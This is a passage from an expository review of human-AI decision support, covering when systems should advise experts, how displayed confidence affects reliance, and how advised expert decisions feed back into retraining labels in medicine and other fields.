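Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the cost of reconsidering. Where no rule applies, the system gives no advice and the person's own answer stands. A recommendation that contradicts the person is therefore worthwhile when *p* × (the chance that the advice is right − the chance that it is wrong) exceeds *c*. This is the same comparison as in the opening, but with a separate estimate for each case instead of the 40%.

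The search starts with no rules. It repeatedly picks a case that adds to the total, adds or removes a rule to fix that case, and usually keeps the change only if the total falls. Wrong advice that the person would reject anyway adds little to the total, so the search mostly produces rules for cases where advice can change the person's decision.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on simulated people. A "rational" person accepted advice only on the kinds of case they were bad at, an "irrational" person accepted it only on the kinds they were good at, and a "neutral" person was in between. The table gives error rates on a set of loan decisions when reconsidering carries no penalty. It compares TeamRules with two other methods. One uses the person's past decisions but does not account for whether they accept advice. The other trains its rules only for accuracy and always gives advice.

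| Simulated person | Alone | TeamRules | Ignores acceptance | Always advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

Constant advice worked best for the rational person, who knew when to use it. The irrational person accepted advice only on cases they already got right, so advice could only hurt them, and TeamRules gave none. The neutral person is probably the most realistic, and for them TeamRules beat the method that ignores whether people accept advice by only 0.4 points.

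In these tests, TeamRules was given exact information about which advice each person would accept. The researchers also tested it, at a reconsidering cost of 0.3, with a discretion model that learned this from fewer and fewer examples. TeamRules generally outperformed the method that ignores acceptance until the discretion model's accuracy fell to between 60% and 85%, depending on the setting. A real expert would have to respond to a lot of contradictory advice before a discretion model became that accurate.

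*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes the person with a single number, so its model needs much less data. The person follows the recommendation with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise does what they have always done. The paper is about sequences of decisions in which one choice affects the next.

One of their examples shows how following most of the advice can be worse than following none. In medical terms, suppose a doctor's usual treatment is worth 0.50. A new treatment is worth 0.55 if the doctor also follows the algorithm's advice on how to continue it, but does serious harm if the doctor continues it out of habit in the usual way. With the paper's numbers and a discount factor of 0.5, recommending the new treatment is worth

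0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

A doctor who follows each recommendation with probability θ = 80% ends up with 0.38, compared with 0.50 without the algorithm. The system should recommend the new treatment only if θ is above 95%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring adherence can be arbitrarily large. If designers know only a range for θ, they should plan for the lowest value.

For a radiologist who reads one unrelated scan after another, though, partial adherence reduces the benefit of a recommendation without changing which recommendation is best. It affected that choice in the opening example only because reconsidering had a downside. The paper's tests are simulations. In one about machine maintenance, ignoring adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return.

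Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a field study by Sun and colleagues in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. An algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for items that can fold or compress, and packers often overruled it. The researchers changed the recommendation for orders that packers were more likely than not to overrule. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Packers sometimes disagreed because they knew things the algorithm didn't account for, so predicting their disagreement also improved the advice.

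### Predicting where people go wrong

Other systems model the person's mistakes instead of their willingness to take advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen had people estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. The system used each person's first estimate to choose whether to show them an algorithm's estimate.

This advising policy was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people. Each prediction was labeled "advise" if the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person, which happened a third of the time. The policy therefore learns when the algorithm is likely to be more accurate, but not how people respond to advice. It also doesn't account for the time and effort people spend reconsidering their predictions.

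In the test, 1,096 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 50 defendants each. In the table, the system chooses correctly if it shows the algorithm's estimate when that estimate is closer to the truth than the person's, and stays silent otherwise. The score is 1 minus the average squared error.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Correct choices | Score | Estimates adopted exactly |
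|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Whenever it was closer to the truth | 100% | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The last row requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it is an upper limit. The learned policy did slightly better than constant advice while showing the estimate for only 37% of defendants. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, higher than people using the learned policy, but those people had a lower average absolute error.

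The improvement involved a trade-off that courts might not want. When estimates above 30% are counted as high risk, the false alarm rate fell from 38% with constant advice to 23% with the learned policy. But the share of actual violators whom people rated as low risk rose from 42% to 51%.

A designer who knows why people make mistakes can also change the recommendation itself. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 online participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants saw which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. A chart showed all participants how role and personality type together determined whether an applicant was good. Applicants for engineer roles were always good, so participants needed no help with them.

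Participants made 69.5% of decisions correctly without advice. The first algorithm recommended hiring whenever at least half the applicants of a personality type were good, which is the best rule for an algorithm deciding alone. Participants who used it reached 76.2%, about the same as the algorithm by itself. The second algorithm left engineers out of the calculation, which changed its recommendation for one personality type from "hire" to "don't hire". Participants who used it reached 81.6%. They overrode it more often than the first (26% of the time against 20%), and were often right to, because they knew which applicants were engineers.

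A more elaborate version also gave no recommendation for two personality types. An ideal reasoner using it would have been right 96% of the time, but participants were right 80.1% of the time. Of everyone who received recommendations, 39% had failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked, so a design that assumes perfect understanding may not achieve its theoretical advantage.

In this experiment the designers knew exactly what participants knew. For the usual situation, in which they have only records of unaided decisions and the truth, McLaughlin and Spiess propose "learning from mistakes". Suppose the two kinds of error are equally costly, and people are at least κ times as likely to accept advice when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right. For each kind of case, the system looks at the applicants whom people hired unaided. It recommends against hiring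 if the share of mistakes among them is at least

1 / (1 + κ)

It treats unaided rejections the same way. If both recommendations qualify, it picks the one with the larger guaranteed gain, and if neither does, it gives no recommendation. When κ is 1, the threshold is one half and the rule is the same as ordinary deferral fitted on unaided decisions. If people are twice as likely to accept advice that corrects them, the threshold falls to one third and the system should advise more often. If they are half as likely, the threshold rises to two thirds.

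McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result over every pattern of response that fits their assumptions. The designer still has to choose κ, because it can't be estimated from records of unaided decisions. They also assume that when the system gives no advice, decisions are no worse than they would be without the system. This assumption is questionable, given the earlier finding in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that false negatives rose when a system withheld predictions.

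### Fitting the model's confidence to its user

A designer can also use a model of the person when training the classifier. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assume a rational user who either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and works out the answer alone. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *L*, and working alone costs *k* in effort. The user accepts when the classifier's confidence is at least

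*u* − *k* / (1 + *L*)

For a user who is always right when working alone, with *k* = 0.5 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the classifier's accuracy doesn't matter because the user will do the work anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore train the classifier to be accurate and confident above the threshold, at the expense of cases below it.

The tests covered six datasets and two kinds of classifier, with a modelled user in place of real people. The expected payoff, which the training maximised, rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the payoff from the answers actually given fell in 9. On one credit dataset, the retrained linear classifier had low confidence in every prediction, so the modelled user did all the work and the payoff was 0.50, compared with 0.575 for the ordinary classifier.

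The payoff in the training objective differs from the user's actual payoff because the objective gives only partial credit for advice offered with less than full confidence. If the classifier recommends the right answer with 80% confidence, the objective counts 0.6, but a user who accepts the recommendation earns the full 1. Modeling the user correctly helps little if the objective doesn't measure what the user earns.

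Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, change the confidence a classifier displays but not the classifier itself. They first collected about 7,900 responses from 246 people on four tasks, such as naming the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm. People answered on a slider, saw the advice and could then move the slider. They moved it about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the slider, and another to predict how far.

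They then used the two networks to find the best way of altering the advice. The recommended answer stays the same, but its displayed log-odds become

*a* × (original log-odds) + *b*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, for example, advice that deserves 60% confidence appears as 80%, and advice that deserves 80% appears as 92%. The version fitted to people's responses had a large *b*, so even low-confidence advice appeared with high confidence.

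In new experiments, the inflated advice improved Americans' accuracy on nearly all the tasks and raised the accuracy of 100 people in Britain by an average of 5.2 points. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was far better than the participants. On paintings, for example, the advice was 90% accurate, compared with 64% for people alone. Almost anything that made people follow such advice would have helped. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and no experts took part.

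### Is it acceptable to display a confidence the model doesn't have?

The argument for inflating confidence is that a display should lead to good decisions. If people treat "70%" as though it meant 60%, they will underestimate how likely the AI is to be right even when the displayed number is accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that the altered number could be a nudge that helps people absorb the information.

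The argument against inflating the displayed confidence is that the person relying on the number doesn't know it is false. A doctor who orders a biopsy because the screen showed 80% has to answer for that decision, and can't explain it properly if the real figure was 60%. Inflation also strengthens both wrong and right advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead users and say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use.

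Users who learn how often the advice is right may also notice the inflation. Over 50 cases displayed at 80%, a radiologist would expect about 40 correct predictions but would see about 30 if the true rate were 60%. They might then discount every number the tool displays, including the nearly accurate ones. Participants in the original experiment got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the inflation. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's calculation for fact-checkers suggests that the benefit would last only until users learned what the numbers meant. It doesn't include any further loss of trust from feeling deceived.

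Some designs influence people without stating anything false. For example, Dreyfuss and Hoong showed loan specialists yes-or-no messages that were vague but true. Noti and Chen trained their risk algorithm separately from the policy that decides when to show its estimates, partly to keep the algorithm from biasing those estimates to influence people.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose changing the confidence values while keeping them calibrated. Calibrated values can be correct on average but still hard for an expert to use. Suppose a tool gives some patients a 60% chance of disease and others a 70% chance, and both figures are correct overall. But among the patients the radiologist is unsure about, 70% of those given the lower figure have the disease, compared with only 60% of those given the higher one. To decide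 well on these patients, the radiologist would have to treat the lower figure as a sign of higher risk, which few people would think to do.

Their condition, human-alignment, relates the displayed confidence to the expert's own. They prove that if it holds exactly, some best policy is monotone, so the expert never needs to trust a higher number less. If it holds approximately, a monotone policy is close to the best. Designers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means making the numbers correct within many groups of cases as well as overall. Here the groups depend on the expert's own confidence, so in the example the tool's numbers would have to be correct for the unsure cases taken separately. Designers therefore need records of how confident experts were before they saw the tool's number. Alignment makes a good policy easier to find but doesn't guarantee that experts will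 find it.

The best way to distort an AI's predictions, if any distortion is acceptable, may depend on whether the aim is to improve the current decision or the person's later judgment. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, first with feedback on the right answers, then with an AI's prediction shown after each judgment, and finally alone. The AI was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy, another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

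Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated when working alone. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.04, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. Their accuracy improved no more than the other groups'. Understating the model's confidence taught people in this study to be less overconfident, while Vodrahalli and colleagues improved decisions by overstating it. Both displays misreport the model's confidence, so an improvement in users doesn't show that a display is honest.

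### When the model of the person is wrong

In the opening example, a system with the correct value of *u*, 0.60, was right to advise a person who switches in 40% of disagreements. If the true switching rate had been below about 17%, it should have given no advice. For the person with *u* = 0.80, giving no advice is right only if the switching rate is below 58%.

The system's own behaviour can change that rate, because people respond more strongly to scarcer advice. In the random group of Noti and Chen's experiment, people who received advice more often tended to adopt it exactly less often (correlation −0.23). Across groups, people adopted 31% of estimates when they always saw them and 74% when the learned policy chose when to show them, although the policy also chose better moments to advise. Suppose a system stays silent on the *u* = 0.80 cases because people switch only 40% of the time.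 If the resulting scarcity raises the switching rate above 58%, advising on those cases becomes worthwhile, but doing so makes advice common again and the rate may fall back. A discretion model like the one in TeamRules, trained on responses to one pattern of advice, would not capture this effect.

Advice can also change people's unaided judgment. Noti and Chen's algorithm never gave a defendant a risk of zero. People who never saw its estimates chose zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who saw every estimate almost stopped choosing zero, even in their initial, unaided predictions, while those advised by the learned policy still chose it 11.0% of the time. Constant advice had made people's predictions more like the algorithm's, including in cases where their own judgment had been better than usual.

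Experience doesn't always correct such problems. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker learns whether a machine was right only if they choose to act, as when a biopsy reveals whether a suspicious growth was cancer. Even a rational decision-maker may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may go on overruling it indefinitely.

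Designers could measure how people respond to recommendations instead of assuming it. McLaughlin and Spiess describe assigning cases at random to several recommendation rules, then combining the rules by using, for each kind of case, the one that produced the best outcomes. This works if people respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. If they respond more strongly to rare advice, the combined rule may perform differently from the rules it came from, and the designers would have to test it separately.

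## What happens when advised decisions become training labels?

Hospitals and companies retrain their models as patients, equipment and practices change, and the cheapest new labels are usually decisions their experts have already made. If the experts saw the old model's predictions before deciding, those decisions are advised labels and contain some of its mistakes. The next model learns from these labels, and its predictions then influence the expert decisions used to train the model after that.

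When a decision changes the data used to train or check later models, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this an ML model feedback loop. There is no loop if each case would have entered the data with the same label regardless of the decision.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review from October 2026, describes a label feedback loop that Day and colleagues discovered while retraining an AI system already in use at a clinical laboratory. The AI had influenced people's classifications, which then entered the new training set and affected how well the updated model appeared to perform. The system is probably Mayo Clinic's software for identifying what kidney stones are made of, which Day and a co-author helped develop. The clinic analyses more than 90,000 stones a year, according to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *New AI-augmented test refines kidney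 stone analysis*, so influenced labels would accumulate quickly.

Some developers plan from the start to train on advised decisions because correcting a suggested label is faster than making one. The system in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which collects labels for eye disease, always shows clinicians the AI's marks first. Its developers acknowledge that clinicians may accept the AI's confident mistakes, and that nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

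### How errors pass from one model to the next

Take a task with two possible labels. The current model is wrong with probability *e* and the unaided expert with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. An expert who would have been right adopts wrong advice with probability α. An expert who would have been wrong adopts right advice with probability β. The stored label is then wrong in three situations:

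- The model and the expert are both wrong, which has probability *eh*.
- Only the model is wrong and the expert adopts its answer, which has probability *e*(1 − *h*)α.
- Only the expert is wrong and keeps their answer, which has probability (1 − *e*)*h*(1 − β).

If the new model makes errors at the same rate as its labels, then

next error = *e*[*h* + α(1 − *h*)] + (1 − *e*)*h*(1 − β)

When experts follow good and bad advice equally often, α = β and this simplifies to

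next error = α*e* + (1 − α)*h*

The model's error rate then moves towards the experts', but each round closes only a fraction 1 − α of the gap. In the table, the model starts out wrong 30% of the time, and the experts are wrong 10% of the time.

| Round of retraining | α = β = 0.9 | α = 0.8, β = 0.5 | α = 0.3, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After 1 round | 28.0% | 28.1% | 13.9% |
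| After 5 rounds | 21.8% | 24.0% | 6.1% |
| After 10 rounds | 17.0% | 22.3% | 6.0% |
| Eventually | 10.0% | 21.7% | 6.0% |

In the first column, the error is still above 20% after five rounds with advised labels, whereas labels from unaided experts would have brought it down to 10% in one round.

In the second column, the experts adopt wrong advice more readily than right advice, and the model never gets close to their unaided accuracy. This could happen if the model's mistakes look convincing and its corrections don't. In the third column, the experts are good at telling right advice from wrong, and the model ends up better than they were alone. The error settles where

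*e* / (1 − *e*) = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [(1 − β) / (1 − α)]

so the long-run result is worse than the unaided expert whenever α is larger than β.

The 21.7% depends on the model's errors being independent of the experts', but the first column does not. If the model made every mistake the experts make and some others too, it could not correct any of theirs. β would then make no difference, and the error in the second column would also drift down to 10%.

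An adoption rate of 0.9 is high compared with estimates from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If the least experienced radiologists were as accurate alone as they were with correct suggestions, wrong suggestions changed about 75% of the ratings they would otherwise have gotten right. The same calculation gives about 45% for the most experienced group.

### The loop hides itself

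A hospital that checks the first model against the advised labels will think the model is much more accurate than it is. The model and the label disagree only when the expert overrules the model. With α = β = 0.9, the expert correctly overrules a wrong prediction in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1) and wrongly overrules a correct one in 0.7% (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1). The hospital therefore measures an error rate of 3.4%, when the true rate is 30%.

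This also makes deferral rules go wrong. Suppose the hospital wants a new rule, so it treats the stored labels as the truth and compares the model with a second expert whose errors are independent of the first's.

| | Actually right | Matches the stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 70.0% | 96.6% |
| Second expert, shown the prediction | 72.0% | 93.7% |
| Second expert, working alone | 90.0% | 67.6% |

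The labels count an expert's correct disagreements with the model as mistakes, so the unaided expert scores far worse than the others despite being by far the most accurate. A rule fitted to these labels would give every case of this kind to the model. The deferral rules discussed earlier had a different problem, which was that they used unaided accuracy to predict advised accuracy. This rule fails even if the hospital measures experts in the right conditions, because it checks them against wrong answers.

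Once the rule stops deferring cases to experts, the hospital stops collecting expert decisions on them. If it stores the model's own output as the label instead, α and β are both effectively 1, and no one can detect the errors from the new data.

Bad labels in a test set can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten standard test sets. On the mislabelled examples, more flexible models scored higher than simpler ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected labels. With slightly more label errors, the wrong model would have scored higher overall.

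### Simulations with hospital records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop with a model that predicts which patients will die, using data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. In the scenario, doctors give palliative care to a patient the model wrongly predicts will die, and the patient dies for lack of treatment. The hospital records the death, and the next model learns to predict death for similar patients. The simulation ignores cases where the model wrongly predicts survival, on the assumption that those patients die even if they are treated.

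When the simulated doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate started at 20% and rose with each update. The AUC of a logistic regression hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order even as its decision boundary shifted and it flagged more patients who would have survived. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

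The recursion above gives a milder result than the simulation. It assumes that the new model makes mistakes exactly as often as its labels do, so the error stays constant if experts adopt all advice. In the simulation, the model also generalised from patients with altered labels to similar patients, so the errors spread.

Never updating the model isn't a good solution either. In one comparison, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one updated every year on data influenced by AI advice. But a model updated every year on data without that influence did better than both.

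Partial trust slowed the damage considerably. Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with one kind of model but not with a random forest. The doctors judged the model by its false positives on the original training data. The random forest's threshold had risen, which made those errors rarer, so the doctors kept trusting it.

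A follow-up by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked at which design choices make the loop worse:

- **Threshold.** The threshold that gave the best initial balance of precision and sensitivity had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter one, at 9%, did slightly worse at first but better on average after the first few years.
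- **Flexibility.** A large neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because it could fit the false labels more closely. With clean labels, the large network eventually did better.
- **Old data.** Frequent retraining did little extra harm if developers kept all the earlier data. It did much more harm if they kept only recent cases, since the clean data from before deployment then disappeared.

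The last two results conflict with common practice, which favours flexible models and recent data. Hospitals also often run a silent trial first, in which the model makes predictions on new patients but nobody sees the predictions. A silent trial can't detect this loop, because unseen predictions can't influence labels.

No doctors took part in either study, and the second one mostly assumed that every false positive becomes a false label. Both show how a feedback loop could develop, but not how fast one would in a real hospital.

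### When the loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a limit on how far such a loop can drift. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*. The researchers track a bias, such as the share of pictures labelled "dog". If training adds at most δ to whatever bias is already in the data, and δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then the total added bias never exceeds

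δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

With half the new labels from people, the limit is 2δ, and with a fifth it is 5δ, however many rounds follow.

This result also applies to advised experts who follow good and bad advice equally often. Their labels are equivalent to a mixture in which a share α comes from the model and the rest from unaided experts. The multiplier is 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. Even if an expert signs off on every label at a hospital, only a tenth of the labels may come from independent human judgment.

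The size of δ depends on how a model labels ambiguous cases. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of healthcare workers, with nothing in the images to show whether they are doctors or nurses, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the more likely label will label them all "nurse". A model that picks "nurse" two thirds of the time will be wrong more often but will preserve the proportions.

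Two of their experiments show the difference. In the first, half the pictures were dogs. After 90 rounds, the share the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. Accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold. In the second, the pictures showed activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the labels, and to 95% when it supplied half.

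Picking the likelier label also changes the recursion. Suppose the first model always gets certain recognisable kinds of case wrong. With *h* = 0.1 and α = 0.9, 91% of the advised labels on those cases are wrong. A new model that learns the most common label for each kind of case will repeat all of these mistakes, so the error will stay at 30% instead of drifting down to 10%. If α is below about 0.44, most of the labels on those cases are right, and the new model corrects all of the mistakes in one round. Small differences in how readily experts accept wrong advice can therefore determine whether a systematic error disappears or becomes permanent.

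Some annotators resist wrong suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators who saw suggestions from a fixed model corrected many of them on certain types of tweet. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people reviewing AI-suggested labels, found that reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. The error in a dataset may therefore depend on who labelled it.

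### When the experts absorb the bias

The recursion treats *h* as fixed, but experts who work with a biased model may become more biased themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this with members of the public in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder on average, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

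A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers output "more sad" 65% of the time. The researchers traced this amplification to noise in the labels. When they trained the network on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight lean, it output "more sad" every time, because the lean was the only pattern it could learn. This matches the nurse example and suggests that advised labels are most dangerous on hard cases, where experts disagree.

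New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the biased network's answer, and could change their own. They switched in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also shifted toward "more sad", from 49.9% before working with the network to an average of 56.3% while working with it and 61.4% in the last block. In a comparison group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's, the bias did not grow.

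If something similar happens to experts, their unaided decisions stop being a fixed standard. Suppose α = β = 0.9, and the experts' own error rate also moves a tenth of the way towards the model's in each round. Both error rates then end up at 20%, halfway between their starting values.

The faces appeared only briefly, and participants had no training in the task, so radiologists may be harder to influence. The experiment also did not train another network on the new participants' answers, so it covers only one round of the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot also report the opposite effect, in which people's judgments improved when they worked with an accurate model.

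### When nobody checks the cases left alone

The doctor in the earlier biopsy example, who learns the truth only by ordering a biopsy, may never find out how good the machine is. De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* compares this doctor with one who decides without the machine's influence and one who never overrules it. Both of those doctors eventually become certain in their beliefs about the machine. The first doctor may not, because they combine the machine's judgment with their own, so their current opinion of the machine affects which cases they check. ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, points out that a doctor may therefore overrule a better machine without generally disliking algorithms.

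If an AI model calls a growth harmless and the doctor agrees, nobody takes a biopsy, and the hospital may record the case as healthy. Biopsies therefore reveal the model's false alarms much more often than its misses, and a new model trained on these records will tend to repeat the misses.

### Keeping some decisions unaided

The most direct remedy is to have experts label some cases without seeing a prediction. Developers can use these labels for testing, training or both.

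For testing, even a modest number is very informative. In the running example, the first model disagrees with unaided experts on 34% of cases, compared with 3.4% for advised ones. The 34% is slightly too high because it includes the experts' own mistakes. If the hospital knows that *h* is 10% and the errors are independent, it can correct for this:

(0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.30

With 1,000 unaided decisions, the margin of error on the 34% is about 3 points.

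*A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks*, which covers tumours and lymph nodes, follows this approach. For the training scans, junior doctors and then radiologists corrected outlines drawn by an AI. For the test scans, two expert radiologists drew every outline from scratch and settled their disagreements by discussion. Drawing outlines from scratch is slow, and the test set has only eight patients.

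Unaided labels help training less when they are a small part of a large set. If 10% of labels are unaided and the rest come from experts with α = β = 0.9, the error after five rounds is 17.0% instead of 21.8%. Training only on the unaided labels would reduce it to 10% in one round if there were enough of them, but for rare diseases there may not be. Breast screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, so a tenth of 50,000 scans would contain about 30 cancers.

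Experts can produce unaided labels by rereading old cases, which takes their time but doesn't affect anyone's care. Or a hospital can withhold the prediction on a random share of new cases, so that experts produce unaided labels while making decisions their patients already need. Random withholding also shows how advice affects accuracy. Its effect on patients depends on how good the advice is. If advice raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, withholding it in 10% of cases leads to 3 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients. In the running example, advice lowers experts' accuracy from 90% to 72%, so withholding it would help patients.

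Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept algorithms that randomise decisions, because doctors may not trust a system that treats two similar patients differently. Randomly withholding predictions should be easier to accept because the doctor still makes the decision, though a doctor may object to losing a useful tool on a difficult case. Cases without predictions also show what experts can do alone now, which may differ from what they could do before they started using AI.

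### Recording what the expert saw

An easier step is to store, with every label, which model was running, what it predicted and whether the expert saw the prediction. Without this record, nobody can later tell which labels were made with AI advice.

Logs can also help detect over-reliance on AI early. *ESR Essentials*, European guidance for radiologists on outlining organs and tumours in scans, suggests tracking how closely the AI's outline matches the final one and how long radiologists spend adjusting it. If the match improves and adjustment time falls while the model stays the same, radiologists may be accepting outlines too readily. This pattern is worth investigating but doesn't prove a problem, because it could also appear if the scans had become easier or radiologists had become faster at editing.

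A log doesn't show what an expert would have decided alone. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend recording doctors' opinions just before and just after they see the prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients because this interrupts work. They also recommend leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the next training set. Asking for a first opinion may make doctors less willing to change their minds, as it seemed to do with the veterinary radiologists, so α and β measured this way may be lower than in everyday use.

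### Waiting for outcomes

A later outcome, such as a biopsy result or a cancer found two years later, can replace the expert's opinion as the label. This works best when the expert's decision can't change the correct label. For example, a radiologist's report doesn't affect whether a tumour was present on the day of the scan. The drawbacks are delay and missing results, since patients whom doctors send home may never have the test.

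Predictions about the future are harder, because acting on them changes what happens. Suppose doctors give a treatment to anyone whose risk of death is above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk. The first model correctly predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients. Doctors treat them, and 20% die. A new model trained on these outcomes, all accurately labeled, predicts a 20% risk for the same group, so doctors stop treating them and 40% die.

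*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses how replacing a risk score that already guides treatment produces a miscalibrated one. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that the more successful a tool is at changing care, the more it distorts the data used to update it. A tool can also distort the data for other models. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation study from Mount Sinai in which a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, which distorts the data for any later model that predicts death.

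To avoid this, developers need to include the treatment in the model and estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate is reliable only if some similar patients went untreated, but withholding an effective treatment to get better data would be much harder to justify than withholding a prediction.

### Cleaning and reweighting the labels

Adam and colleagues compared several methods for repairing a dataset that is already contaminated. Three tried to identify individual false labels, and none of these did better than chance on a set of credit records. Random label errors stand out because they contradict similar cases, but a model's errors are consistent with one another and look like a real pattern.

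The crudest method worked best on the intensive-care data. It discarded every new patient the model had predicted would die. This removes all the labels the model could have corrupted, but it also removes the deaths the model predicted correctly, so the only new deaths left to learn from are those the model missed.

Another method weights each training case by whether learning from it also improves results on a small, clean set of cases. It worked well, but it needs the clean set and a lot of computing. When there was no feedback loop, it did worse than ordinary training because it slowed the model's response to real changes. A third method adjusts training for the model's known false positive rate. It takes almost no extra computing and helped on the intensive-care data, but it was less effective on income data.

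Weights are more dependable when the hospital chooses which cases experts label without seeing a prediction. For example, it could withhold predictions on 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, where wrong advice does the most damage. It would then count each unaided easy case 20 times and each unaided hard case 5 times, so that the training data reflects the normal mix of patients. But a few unusual easy cases can then distort the new model, because each one counts so heavily.
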